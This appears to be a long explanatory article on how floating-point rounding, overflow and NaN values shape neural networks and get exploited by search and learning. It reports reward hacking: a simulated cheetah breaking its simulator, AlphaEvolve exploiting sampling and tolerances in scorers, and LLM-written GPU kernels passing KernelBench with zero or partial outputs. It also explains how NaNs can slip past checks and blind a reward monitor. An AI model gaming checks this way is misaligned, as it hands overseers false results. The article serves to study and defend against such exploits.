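Murphy used ordinary rounding, which is already coarse in float16, instead of flush to zero, and allowed himself only addition and multiplication by constants. The simplest example is x + 128 − 128. Numbers from 128 to 256 are 0.125 apart in float16, and those from 64 to 128 are 0.0625 apart. For x between −1 and 1, the result is therefore a step function, with steps twice as wide on the positive side. It is a poor activation function for backpropagation because its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

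His better function, grad1, multiplies x by 1 − 1/2048 five hundred times and then by 1.3232421875. In real arithmetic the result is 1.036535x. In float16, the numbers between ½ and 1 are exactly 1/2048 apart. Each multiplication should reduce x by x/2048, which is between half a gap and a whole gap, so the rounded result is always one gap lower. The value therefore falls by 1/2048 at every step instead of by a fixed proportion. Starting from 1, it reaches 1 − 500/2048 = 0.755859375, whereas the exact product is about 0.783.

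Below ½ the gaps between floating-point numbers are half as wide, so the value falls half as fast, and this bends the graph. Inputs above about 0.744 stay above ½ for all 500 steps and lose the same amount, so the slope there is 1 before the final scaling. Inputs between ½ and 0.744 cross ½ on the way down, so the slope there is ½. The same pattern repeats at half the size between ¼ and ½, and so on towards zero, which makes the graph a zigzag.

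Murphy trained with backpropagation. Float16 has only 65,536 bit patterns, so he stored the computed value of grad1 for every input and calculated a smoothed derivative from those values. Backpropagation works if someone supplies the derivative of the function as computed, including its rounding. Foerster's description of training by backpropagation as "difficult or impossible" applies to libraries that use the derivative of the real-number formula.

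Murphy compared several functions in otherwise identical networks, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For the functions that are mathematically linear, he also multiplied all the layers together into a single layer and tested that. The table gives the accuracy on test images. Leaky ReLU is ReLU with a slight slope for negative numbers.

| Function between layers | MNIST | MNIST, merged | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, merged |
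|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | 99.39% | – | 73.11% | – |
| grad1 | 97.29% | 39.19% | 53.56% | 30.58% |
| x + 64 − 64 | 82.66% | 82.01% | 43.60% | 32.76% |
| None (identity) | 81.96% | 81.98% | 41.07% | 41.04% |

On MNIST, grad1 beats the identity by 15 percentage points with the same design and training method, and merging its layers removes most of its accuracy, so the trained network depends on rounding. Murphy points out that part of the drop occurs because 1.036535x is a poor straight-line fit to grad1, which gives the merged layer the wrong scale. He also says his training software is weak, and the identity's 82% is low for a linear classifier on MNIST. But grad1 also beats the 92% that Foerster got from backpropagation.

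In a third test, the networks judged which side was ahead in chess positions. With grad1, the network agreed with the chess program Stockfish 78.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% with leaky ReLU and 76.0% with the identity.

The bottom row of the table shows that rounding has little effect when the network isn't designed to exploit it. Merging the identity network changed its accuracy by 0.02 and 0.03 points. Murphy takes the difference as a hint that deep networks may use rounding internally, but it is only a few test images and could easily be chance.

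### What floating-point networks can express

Foerster and Murphy showed that particular networks could exploit floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any function of d real inputs, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network that returns the function's correctly rounded value at every floating-point input with coordinates between −1 and 1. For any box of inputs in that range, interval arithmetic on the same network also gives exact bounds, which are the smallest and largest rounded values of the function in the box.

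The theorem assumes a format such as float16, bfloat16, float32 or float64, with rounding to nearest, subnormal numbers and sums computed from left to right. The activation function σ must map floating-point numbers to floating-point numbers and meet three conditions. Here u is the unit round-off, m is the smallest normal number, T is the largest power of two in the format, p is the number of significant binary digits and η⁺ is the next floating-point number above η.

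- There are inputs c₁ and c₂ such that σ(c₁) = 0 and |σ(c₂)| is between u/2 + 2u² and 5/4 − 2u. At least one of c₁ and c₂ has size 2m or more, and for inputs between them σ stays between σ(c₁) and σ(c₂).
- There is a number η, with |η| between 32m and 4 − 8u, such that σ(x) ≤ σ(η) < σ(η⁺) ≤ σ(y) whenever x ≤ η and y ≥ η⁺, or the same with all the inequalities between outputs reversed. Both |σ(η)| and |σ(η⁺)| are between 32m and T|η|/64.
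- For the same x and y, |σ(x) − σ(η)| ≤ λ|x − η| and |σ(y) − σ(η⁺)| ≤ λ|y − η⁺|, for some λ between 0 and (T/128) × min(|σ(η)|, 2^(p+2)).

Correctly rounded versions of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other common activation functions qualify. The identity also qualifies, with c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1, η = ½ and λ = 1, so a network with no activation function can compute any rounded function on this range. Because the format keeps subnormals, the network needs only ordinary rounding and doesn't use flush to zero.

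The proof works because rounding merges neighbouring numbers. In float16, for example, x + 128 − 128 turns every x from −1/32 to 1/16 into 0. Hwang and colleagues chain suitable steps to send every input up to a chosen number to one value and every larger input to another. This gives an on-off switch, and sums of such switches can reproduce any finite table of inputs and outputs.

Such a table would usually be far too large to build. Float32 has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, and each pixel in a 784-pixel image could take any of those values. The theorem also provides no way to train a network. The evidence that a search can exploit rounding in networks of practical size comes from the experiments.

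A further theorem is that programs using only floating-point addition, multiplication and constants, with no branches or loops, can reproduce any floating-point program that always finishes, takes finite inputs and never returns NaN. In real arithmetic, such programs compute only polynomials. Murphy had already done part of this in practice. According to a message on libguestfs's mailing list (2023), his paper ends with a computing system that uses only half-precision operations and plays through the first level of *Super Mario* in about 19,000 minutes.

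Neural networks can also be less expressive in floating point than in real arithmetic. Hwang and colleagues describe an activation function that is constant over the whole range of finite floating-point numbers and rises only beyond it. Networks with this function can approximate any continuous function in real arithmetic, but in floating point, those with more than one layer give the same output for 0 and the smallest positive number.

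*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) removed the assumptions that numbers are added from left to right and that activation functions are correctly rounded. Graphics processors often add in a different order, and most software does not round activation functions correctly. The new theorems allow any fixed order of summation, and activation functions with errors of up to 10 ulps on inputs from 0 to 8, subject to some milder conditions. They require only four layers and still cover the identity as an activation function, now for float32 inputs of almost any size.

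Cosine does not qualify. A network has to separate 0 from the smallest positive number in its first layer, because later layers cannot separate inputs that the first layer has made identical. With cosine, this would take a weight so large that larger inputs would overflow to infinity, and the cosine of infinity is NaN. With smaller weights, both inputs end up so close to zero that their cosines round to 1.

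### Proofs that rely on linearity

Someone who wants to prove a property of a network may first merge consecutive linear layers, because a smaller network is easier to analyse. This is valid if the arithmetic is exact, as it is in the real-number model. But with Murphy's grad1 network, merging would reduce accuracy from 97% to 39%, so a property proved for the merged network might not hold for the original.

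Another shortcut is to check a linear function only at the corners of a box, because its maximum over the box occurs at one of them. Murphy's paper contains a good counterexample, x − 4096 − x + 4096, which is 0 for every real x. In float16, working from left to right, it is 0 at x = −3 and at x = 0. At x = −1.5, the first subtraction gives −4097.5, which rounds to −4096. Subtracting x then gives −4094.5, which rounds to −4094, and the final result is 2. Checking only the ends of the range from −3 to 0 would miss this value, even with exactly the same arithmetic as the program.

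Interval arithmetic catches this case if it follows the program operation by operation. For x between −3 and 0, it gives the range from −4 to 4, which is wide but includes 2. Hwang and colleagues round both ends of each interval to the nearest number, as the program itself does, so their intervals enclose the results of the floating-point run. The usual outward rounding is meant to enclose the exact result, and a proof about the exact result may not rule out the kind of attack that has fooled verified networks.

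The order of operations also has to match. Park and colleagues prove that a suitable network exists for a given order of summation, but not that one set of weights works for every order. A compiler allowed to rearrange sums could turn Murphy's expression into x − x − 4096 + 4096, which is 0 for every finite x.

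## The simulated cheetah that overflowed its simulator

Unlike Foerster and Murphy, who exploited floating-point arithmetic on purpose, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) broke a physics simulator by accident while tuning the settings of a learning algorithm for *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Some of their agents made a simulated cheetah move so fast that the simulator stopped with an error. The agents were rewarded for the speed, and the error only ended their runs. But in a program with slightly different checks, which are easy to write by mistake, an invalid number can raise a score.

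### A cartwheel at 180 kilometres per hour

HalfCheetah is a standard task in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The cheetah has two legs and six motors, and it moves only in a vertical plane. At each step, the agent receives a reward close to the cheetah's forward speed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the cheetah falls over.

Zhang and colleagues used PETS, an algorithm that models the simulator by training several neural networks to predict the effect of each action. Before acting, a planner uses these networks to evaluate hundreds of action sequences, keeps the best tenth, generates similar ones and repeats this a few times. By default, it looks 30 steps ahead.

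A human expert had chosen those defaults, but Zhang and colleagues let four automatic search methods choose the settings. One of them, population-based training, works much like evolution. It trains 40 agents at once, and after every five episodes it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, usually with slightly altered settings. The copies also inherit the networks and their training data, so what one agent learns can spread quickly.

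The task's designers expected the cheetah to run, but some of the tuned agents learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel, and repeated cartwheels built up far more speed than running (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*). With population-based training, the top five agents averaged about 50,000 points. Automatic tuning raised the final score to about ten times what the expert's settings achieved. Since the reward is roughly the forward speed, 50,000 points in 1,000 steps means an average of about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour.

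One of the four search methods hardly ever found the cartwheel. It was a variant of population-based training that regularly replaced poor performers with good agents from earlier in the search. An agent has to fall before it can learn to roll, and this variant removed agents that fell. All of its agents instead learned to run fast, as the designers had wanted, and most finished with around 10,000 points when the search tuned the planner.

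### What the overflow did

Lambert and colleagues report that MuJoCo logged a warning similar to "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC at DOF 0" at a simulated time of 40.42 seconds. QACC is MuJoCo's list of accelerations, and DOF 0 is its first entry, the cheetah's horizontal acceleration. Zhang and colleagues call the event a numerical overflow. The warning alone does not prove this, because MuJoCo also issues it for any value above 10¹⁰, which is far below the limit of float64.

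The overflow probably lowered the agent's score. Each step covers 0.05 seconds, so a full episode lasts 50 seconds. An error at 40.42 seconds leaves about 190 steps unplayed, which would have added nearly 10,000 points at the average speed above. The published scores also show no gain from an invalid number. A single infinite or NaN score among the top five agents would have made their average infinite or NaN. Instead, Zhang and colleagues end their curves where a third of the population had stopped training because of the error.

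The cartwheel may have exploited a different simulator error. MuJoCo calculates the cheetah's motion in steps of 0.01 seconds. At 50 metres per second, the cheetah travels half a metre per step, about half its body length, so the simulation of its limbs hitting the ground is coarse. The cheetah may have gained energy from these coarse steps, as Cheney's soft robots did when they sank into the floor between steps. Replaying the same actions with a shorter time step would test this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report doing so.

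Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, later described the case as simulator exploitation in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*. He argues that the difference between simulation and reality prevents some of the worst exploits in robotics, because physical motion is orders of magnitude slower than computers and slows the feedback between an agent and the world. An agent that manages email or bank accounts lacks this protection because it acts in a purely digital world, where feedback arrives very quickly.

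### Checks that a NaN passes

To raise a score, an invalid number has to get past the program's checks, and the score itself has to come out high. The first part is easy. Every ordered comparison with a NaN is false, so two checks that are equivalent for real numbers treat it differently:

| Check | Height 0.1 | Height 0.5 | Height NaN |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode if height < 0.2 | ends | continues | continues |
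| End the episode if not (height >= 0.2) | ends | continues | ends |

Such a check can strongly affect what an agent learns. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behaviour, describes a walking task from which Batra and colleagues deliberately removed the height check. The simulated humanoid immediately fell over and learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. A NaN height would also disable the check completely, but the position and speed would soon become NaN too, as would any reward calculated from them.

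The trick therefore works best when the score does not depend on the broken quantity. For example, in CartPole, a beginner's task in the widely used Gymnasium library, the agent gets 1 point for every step that it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, up to 500. The episode ends if the cart's position is less than −2.4 or greater than 2.4, or if the pole leans more than 12 degrees to either side. If the position and angle were both NaN, none of these comparisons would be true and the agent would collect all 500 points. Agents cannot do this in practice, because they can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and the episode ends long before any number grows large enough to overflow.

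The penalties in Feldt's simulator probably had the same weakness, and so do many safety constraints. A program might calculate the penalty for excessive force as max(0, force − limit). Python's max function keeps its first argument unless a later one is greater, so a NaN force gives a penalty of 0. Some learning methods also adjust the price of breaking a rule as training proceeds:

new price = max(0, old price + rate × (measured cost − allowed cost))

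If the measured cost is NaN, this line sets the penalty to 0. For a while afterwards, the agent can break the rule with almost no penalty.

Even carefully written checks can fail, because a common compiler option for faster math lets the compiler assume that NaN never occurs. The compiler may then replace the second check in the table with the first, or delete an explicit test for NaN.

### Clipping, ranking and averaging

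Programmers often clip rewards, for example to the range from −1 to 1, so that no single event dominates training. One might expect clipping to deal with invalid values too. It does limit infinity, but what happens to a NaN depends on how the programmer wrote the line. These four Python expressions are equivalent whenever r is a real number:

| Expression | Result if r is NaN |
|---|---|
| max(−1, min(1, r)) | 1 |
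| min(1, max(−1, r)) | −1 |
| max(min(r, 1), −1) | NaN |
| numpy.clip(r, −1, 1) | NaN |

The first version gives a NaN the highest possible reward. Other languages have similar traps. C's fmax, for example, ignores a NaN if its other argument is a number. The 2019 edition of IEEE 754 defines one maximum operation that keeps a NaN and another that ignores it.

Ranking has the same problem. An evolutionary search in Python might use numpy's argmax function to find the best score in an array. If the scores are 3, NaN and 5, argmax returns the position of the NaN. Sorting can also select the NaN, because numpy puts it last, after the largest number, so a program that takes the last few entries as its winners will include it. Sorting the negated scores and taking the first few entries excludes it. Numpy also has a version of argmax, called nanargmax, that ignores NaN.

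Infinity is simpler because it is greater than every finite number, so any correct ranking puts it first. A speed or ratio that overflows to positive infinity therefore gets the highest possible score unless someone has set a limit.

A common shortcut is to replace every NaN with zero, as numpy's nan_to_num function does by default. This is a mistake in tasks where normal rewards are negative, because an agent that made every reward NaN would get a total of 0, which is higher than it could get by doing the task. Zhang and colleagues also tested PETS on two tasks of this kind, the robot-arm tasks Pusher and Reacher, where all the scores were below zero.

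Averages keep the damage going. Many training programs keep a running average such as

new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × reward

If one reward is NaN, the running average is NaN from then on. A user in *NaNs in reward fields in `results` dict*, a discussion among users of the training library Ray, warns that a single NaN corrupts the rest of the metrics. A NaN can also disable a monitor that reports any reward far above the running average. Once the average is NaN, the comparison is always false, so the monitor will miss every later exploit, including those unrelated to arithmetic.

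### Why a NaN more often ruins the agent

Whether an agent can benefit from an invalid number depends on how it learns. An evolutionary search only ranks its candidates and copies the winners. The winner in Feldt's experiment was an ordinary program, and its copies worked as well as the original.

Training methods that use gradients usually subtract a batch's average reward from each reward and divide by the spread. If one reward is infinite, so is the average. For that reward, the subtraction gives infinity minus infinity, which is NaN. The spread is then also NaN, so dividing by it makes every result in the batch NaN. The next update can turn most or all of the network's weights into NaN, leaving the agent unable to exploit the overflow.

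PETS falls somewhere in between. Its planner ranks action sequences and averages the best ones to decide where to search next. A sequence with a NaN score could rank first. If its actions were ordinary numbers, the average would be too, and the planner would move towards the faulty region. NaN actions would make the average NaN, and planning would fail.

The cases people describe on support forums are mostly breakdowns. In *Illegal BroadPhaseUpdateData*, a 2023 discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, a user found that an agent's actions, which had ranged from −1 to 1, ranged from −100,000 to 100,000 after the first round of training. The wheels turned so fast that the robot ended up too far away, and the simulator reported invalid positions. Nothing in the discussion suggests that this improved the score.

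*Policy returning NaN weights and NaN biases*, a discussion on Ray's forum, describes a more ambiguous case. A user was training an agent to control a robot's joints and noticed that repeated large actions made the joint positions NaN. Every copy of the simulation then returned a reward of exactly 0. If the normal rewards were negative, the agent would have had a reason to keep choosing large actions, but the discussion does not include the normal rewards. The user eventually traced the fault to gradients that had become NaN during training. The NaNs appeared after more than 50 million steps with one set of training settings and after only 30,000 with another, which also points to unstable training.

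### Guards against invalid numbers

MuJoCo checks positions, velocities and accelerations at every physics step. If it finds a NaN or a value above 10¹⁰, it records a warning and resets the simulation to its initial state, unless the user has turned off automatic resets. Zhang and colleagues' version of HalfCheetah uses a Python interface that turns the warning into an error, which explains why their runs stopped. The newer interface only logs the warning, so the program continues from the initial state and may not detect the reset.

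Gymnasium's protection varies from task to task. In its Ant task, the four-legged robot counts as healthy only if every number in its state is finite and its height is between 0.2 and 1, so a NaN fails the test and ends the episode. HalfCheetah has no such test because its episodes never end early. Gymnasium also has a general checker that warns about NaN and infinite rewards, but it examines only the first step after the program creates the environment, when such values are least likely.

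Training libraries offer further checks. Stable-Baselines3's *Dealing with NaNs and infs* describes VecCheckNan, an environment wrapper that inspects every action, observation and reward. It reports whether an invalid value came from the agent or the environment, since either can pass a NaN to the other. The user has to add the wrapper, and it only prints a warning unless it is set to stop the program.

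According to the same documentation, numpy's strictest error setting stops the program if a calculation divides by zero or overflows. But adding 1 to an existing NaN causes no error, because under IEEE 754 this is a normal operation. The setting can therefore catch a NaN that first appears in numpy, but not one that comes from a simulator written in another language.

### When a reset becomes a reward

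MuJoCo's automatic reset protects the simulation from invalid numbers, but it also lets the agent return its body to the starting position at once by driving a joint to an extreme speed.

In HalfCheetah, this would be a terrible move. The program calculates speed as the change in position divided by 0.05 seconds, so, ignoring the small charge for using the motors, the rewards add up to

(final position − starting position) / 0.05

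A cheetah that had rolled 2,000 metres would have earned 40,000 points. If MuJoCo then put it back at the start, the program would calculate a speed of −40,000 metres per second for that step, and the cheetah would lose all its points. The same reset would cancel the losses of a cheetah that had moved backwards, but would not give it a net gain.

Breaking the simulation would be rewarded in other tasks. A robot that has to walk to a distant object and then return to its starting point could break the simulation to skip the return journey. In a balancing task that gives reward for every step spent upright, a robot about to fall could do the same to get put back on its feet.

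None of the published collections contains a numerical example of this, but they do contain agents that benefited from other kinds of reset or crash. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list open to public submissions and promoted by DeepMind's safety researchers, includes a game-playing program by Murphy, who later built the half-precision networks. In *Bubble Bobble*, his program let its character die because the game then moved the character to a more useful place. The list also includes game-playing programs that Salge and colleagues evolved in 2008, several of which developed ways to crash the game because programs that lost were more likely to be deleted.

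Dharna and colleagues add a case from Foerster, whose linear network exploited flush to zero. His agents were supposed to learn to fight battles in *StarCraft II*. Their scores rose steadily, but the researchers watched them play and saw that they were running outside the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well for them.

Stopping the program or ending the episode at the first NaN is therefore not enough. An agent that loses a point at every step scores higher when the episode ends early, so it will learn to make that happen. The environment also has to give the failed episode a lower score than any the agent could get by continuing.

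### How many recorded exploits are numerical

Very few collected examples of specification gaming involve floating-point errors. A copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* stored in April 2024 has 62 entries, and two of them mention overflow. One is Feldt's aircraft brake, where the evidence points more to a NaN. The other is the cheetah, and its entry describes the overflow as a result of the high speed, not as the source of the reward. Feldt's programs are therefore the only entry in which an agent probably gained from an invalid number. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 stories, none of which is about rounding, overflow, NaN or infinity. They thank Lambert for contributing, but the cheetah is not among the stories.

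A few other entries might belong in the count. One describes an algorithm that searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and placed them all on top of each other. Many formulas for the energy between two atoms divide by the distance between them, so a division by zero is possible, but the entry mentions only an edge case in the physics model. Another attributes the speed of Sims's twitching creatures to accumulated simulator errors, which came from the time step, not rounding. In a third, an agent playing *Q\*bert* gained almost a million points from a bug the researchers could not explain.

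The low count is weak evidence that such exploits are rare in practice. Researchers are more likely to report a cartwheeling cheetah, which makes a good video, than a NaN, which usually looks like an ordinary programming error that they fix before starting again. Many exploits of this kind would also go unnoticed unless someone compared the run with a more accurate calculation.

The closest example to a numerical exploit in Dharna and colleagues' collection comes from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, recalls that some programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code was written for ordinary floating-point numbers. Others returned lists of identical entries, which triggered special cases in the scoring. These programs could return any value directly, without pushing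 a simulation to its limits. A Python program can return a NaN in one line, so an evaluator for such programs has to test for NaN even if nothing in the task could overflow.

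## Search programs that pass numerical checks without a valid solution

In each round of AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, a language model rewrites the best programs so far and an automatic scorer grades the results. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object with some extreme property, such as the tightest packing of a set of shapes. AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that searched for these objects instead of evolving the objects directly. Each program had a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of scored candidates, so the search had many chances to run into any flaw in the scorer.

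According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the problems and matched it for 36. It also produced false high scores along the way.

### Sampling, tolerance and rounding

A numerical checker can accept a false solution for three reasons. It may test a condition only at sample points, while the condition fails between them. It may allow violations up to a small limit, called a tolerance, and the search may find a false solution whose violations stay within that limit. Or rounding error may make the score wrong. Sampling could let false solutions through even in exact arithmetic. Tolerances are needed because floating-point results seldom satisfy an equation exactly, so a checker without one would reject good solutions.

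The exploits that Georgiev and colleagues describe in most detail come from sampling. In their first problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a function f that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. The overlap at shift t is the integral of f(x)f(x + t), and the score was the smallest overlap for any t from 0 to 1, divided by the square of the integral of |f|. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. But the scorer estimated the integrals from a limited number of values of f, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score. The researchers did not repeat the experiment. They say they would now allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, whose integrals are finite sums, because that restriction had worked on several related problems.

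Another problem is to find how few triangles a large network can contain for a given proportion of all possible links. AlphaEvolve returned 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against links. The scorer joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two of its points can pass below it. AlphaEvolve spaced the points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which made the area smaller than the true minimum. Georgiev and colleagues noticed because the exact curve was already known. They replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold between the points, using the facts that the curve never falls as links are added and never rises with a slope above 3. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

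AlphaEvolve exploited a tolerance most clearly when working on Paul Erdős's question of whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, a co-author of the paper, explains in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that the first checker accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve quickly put many of the points in almost the same place, so that their distances differed too little for the checker to reject them.

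The paper's repaired scorer first scales the polygon to a diameter of 1. It then compares four distances with their average, takes the largest ratio, and divides it by the square of the polygon's shortest side to get the error. This largest ratio is never less than 1, so two neighbouring vertices 10⁻⁹ apart give an error of at least 10¹⁸. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance from it, but none in which every vertex has four.

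Georgiev and colleagues took precautions against rounding error, though they do not describe any false solution that relied on it alone. One problem was to determine whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch each other, which depends on the distances between their axes. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by the sine of the angle between them. For nearly parallel lines, it divides one tiny number by another, and the result can be mostly rounding error. The scorer therefore required all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100. In another problem, about convex polygons among scattered points, a configuration scored minus infinity if two points were too close together or three were nearly in line.

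### What a billionth can buy

Suppose a program has to place as many points as possible in a disc of radius 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, with every two points at least 1 apart. The maximum is 5. The corners of a regular pentagon with sides of 1 fit, but six points are impossible. If one of the six were at the centre, the others would all be less than 1 away from it. Otherwise, two of them would lie in directions at most 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, and since both are less than 1 from the centre, they would be less than 1 from each other.

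Now suppose the checker accepts any distance of at least 1 − 10⁻⁹. Take the centre and six corners of the largest regular hexagon that fits in the disc. The shortest distances between these seven points are 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which the checker accepts, so the tolerance raises the score from 5 to 7.

Enlarging the arrangement until the distances are 1 does not make it valid, because the six corners then lie outside the disc. No other small adjustment can work either, since every valid arrangement has at most five points. Rescaling would work if the task were to fit seven points into the smallest possible disc. The search could then report a radius of 1 − 10⁻⁹, and enlarging the arrangement would remove the false gain of a billionth and give a valid solution with a radius of 1.

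Rescaling therefore works if all the constraints are minimum distances and the overall size is free to change. It fails if something else fixes the size, as the disc did. It also fails for constraints that require equality. For example, enlarging AlphaEvolve's crowded polygon would not change the ratios between its distances.

Even when rescaling works, the slack can matter. It adds up over many constraints, so a row of a million points with a billionth missing from each gap is a thousandth too short. It can also be as large as the improvement a researcher hopes to report. In a problem about the entropy of random variables, AlphaEvolve improved one of the known bounds only in the eighth decimal place, which would be meaningless if the checker had a tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

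A scorer's tolerance can make a check stricter or looser than the problem requires. The block-stacking scorer that Georgiev and colleagues print in full does both. It requires the stack's centre of mass to be behind the table's edge by more than the tolerance, and the evolved program set it back by twice that amount. The checks between blocks are looser, and the program put each centre of mass exactly on the edge of the block below, although the problem requires it to be inside. Moving the blocks back slightly fixes this and barely reduces the overhang.

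### Searching in floating point and certifying exactly

Tao recommends that checkers use exact or interval arithmetic and assume the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain. Exact arithmetic can be slow because adding fractions usually makes their denominators longer. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast but "leaky" floating-point scorer with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions.

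A common compromise is to search in floating point and check only the final solution exactly. Every finite floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two, so a program can convert the solution to exact fractions without changing its value, then retest each condition with no tolerance. To test whether two points are at least 1 apart, it compares the squared distance with 1 to avoid a square root. If a condition fails by a small amount, someone has to adjust the numbers and repeat the test.

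*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes an upper bound on omega, the exponent that measures how fast the work needed to multiply two large square matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve evolved an optimization program that ran for about five hours on one graphics processor and returned a solution that gave the bound. To certify the result, a separate program rounded the solution to fractions and calculated everything that depended on it exactly.

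Most logarithms are not fractions, so the verification program replaces each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever makes the condition harder to meet. For example, to prove that 2 ln 3 is less than 2.2, one can replace ln 3 with 1.0987, which is slightly too large. Doubling that gives 2.1974, which is still less than 2.2, so the true value must be too. The certified bound on omega therefore has no rounding error, even though the search that found it did.

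Other problems need a theorem to get from an approximate solution to an exact one. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that can all touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Georgiev and colleagues penalized overlaps, but in floating point the total penalty often could not reach zero. They accepted penalties below about 10⁻²⁰ and used simple mathematical results to show that an exact arrangement exists.

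If no two points are closer to each other than the farthest point is to the centre, any two points form an angle of at least 60 degrees at the centre. Because only the directions matter, each point can then be moved along its own direction to distance 2, which gives the centres of unit spheres that touch the central sphere without overlapping. If the original coordinates are whole numbers, so are the squared distances, and a computer can compare them exactly.

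Solutions to equations are harder to certify. For a problem about placing points evenly on a sphere, the scorer accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸. Some of the arrangements would improve on published tables, but Georgiev and colleagues call them solution candidates and leave the proof to future work. They suggest rewriting the equations so that a solution is a fixed point of a function, meaning a point the function leaves unchanged, and then using interval arithmetic to show that the function maps a small box around the candidate into itself. If the function is continuous, the box must contain an exact solution.

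The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A scorer that checks the sofa only at separate moments may miss a collision that happens in between, and standard geometry software accumulated errors that were hard to control over thousands of steps. For a three-dimensional version, Georgiev and colleagues therefore divided the sofa into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, less than 2% below an estimate of 1.84.

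A proof checker can also cover infinitely many cases. AlphaEvolve found a construction of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in three-dimensional spaces with finitely many points. The scorer only counted points, so it made no rounding errors, but it could test only some of the prime numbers for which the construction is defined. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof for all these primes, and Google's AlphaProof translated it into the proof-checking language Lean. The proof for four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

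### GPU code that is fast because it is wrong

Exact certification usually doesn't help with programs for graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Correct kernels may add numbers in different orders and get slightly different results, so a test needs some tolerance. Language models now write many kernels, and benchmarks score these kernels by speed if their output is close enough to a reference program's.

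The most common benchmark is KernelBench. For a correct value y and a kernel's value z, its test is

|y − z| ≤ τ + τ|z|

where τ is 10⁻² for 16-bit formats and 10⁻⁴ for float32. If z is 0, the test passes whenever |y| is at most τ. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that a kernel could pass 4 of the 60 problems they examined by returning nothing but zeros in bfloat16, and 2 of them in float32.

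One of these problems is softmax, which turns each row of a table into positive numbers that add up to 1. The rows have 393,216 entries, so an average entry is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 4,000 times smaller than the 16-bit tolerance. Two AI-written kernels passed the test with wrong answers. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384. It appeared to run 1.741 times as fast as the reference, and Agarwal and colleagues considered it their best result for two days. The other filled in only 0.3% of the output. The researchers investigated it because its apparent speed, 283 times that of the reference, was physically impossible for an operation limited by memory access.

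These 2 kernels came from 879 evaluations, and nobody had trained the models to exploit the test. The benchmark's separate check for cheating did not catch them either, because it detects calls to existing libraries and these kernels made none. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may use KernelBench scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which would favour such kernels.

The repaired test compares the error with the size of the correct output. The overall error, √(Σ(z − y)²), must be less than 2% of √(Σy²), and the largest single error must be less than 5% of the largest correct value. An output of zeros has an error of 100% on both measures. Agarwal and colleagues also check how much of the output the kernel wrote and whether the output has known properties of the answer, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. Dividing each error by its own correct value would be unreliable because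 some correct values are almost zero. An earlier version of their test did something similar and made three correct kernels look wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

The flaw is easy to reproduce. In one of 12 new problems that Agarwal and colleagues wrote, the largest correct output was only 1.25 times the tolerance. After they changed the starting values, the smallest such ratio across the problems rose to 38.9.

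### Lower precision for higher speed

A kernel can also do the whole calculation but with fewer digits than the task requires. Numbers in 16-bit formats take half as much memory as float32 numbers, so a kernel limited by memory access can run up to twice as fast with them. An AI agent at Nvidia tried to speed up 235 GPU tasks, and Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) flagged 14.5% of its submissions in *SOL-ExecBench* for gaming the evaluation in some way.

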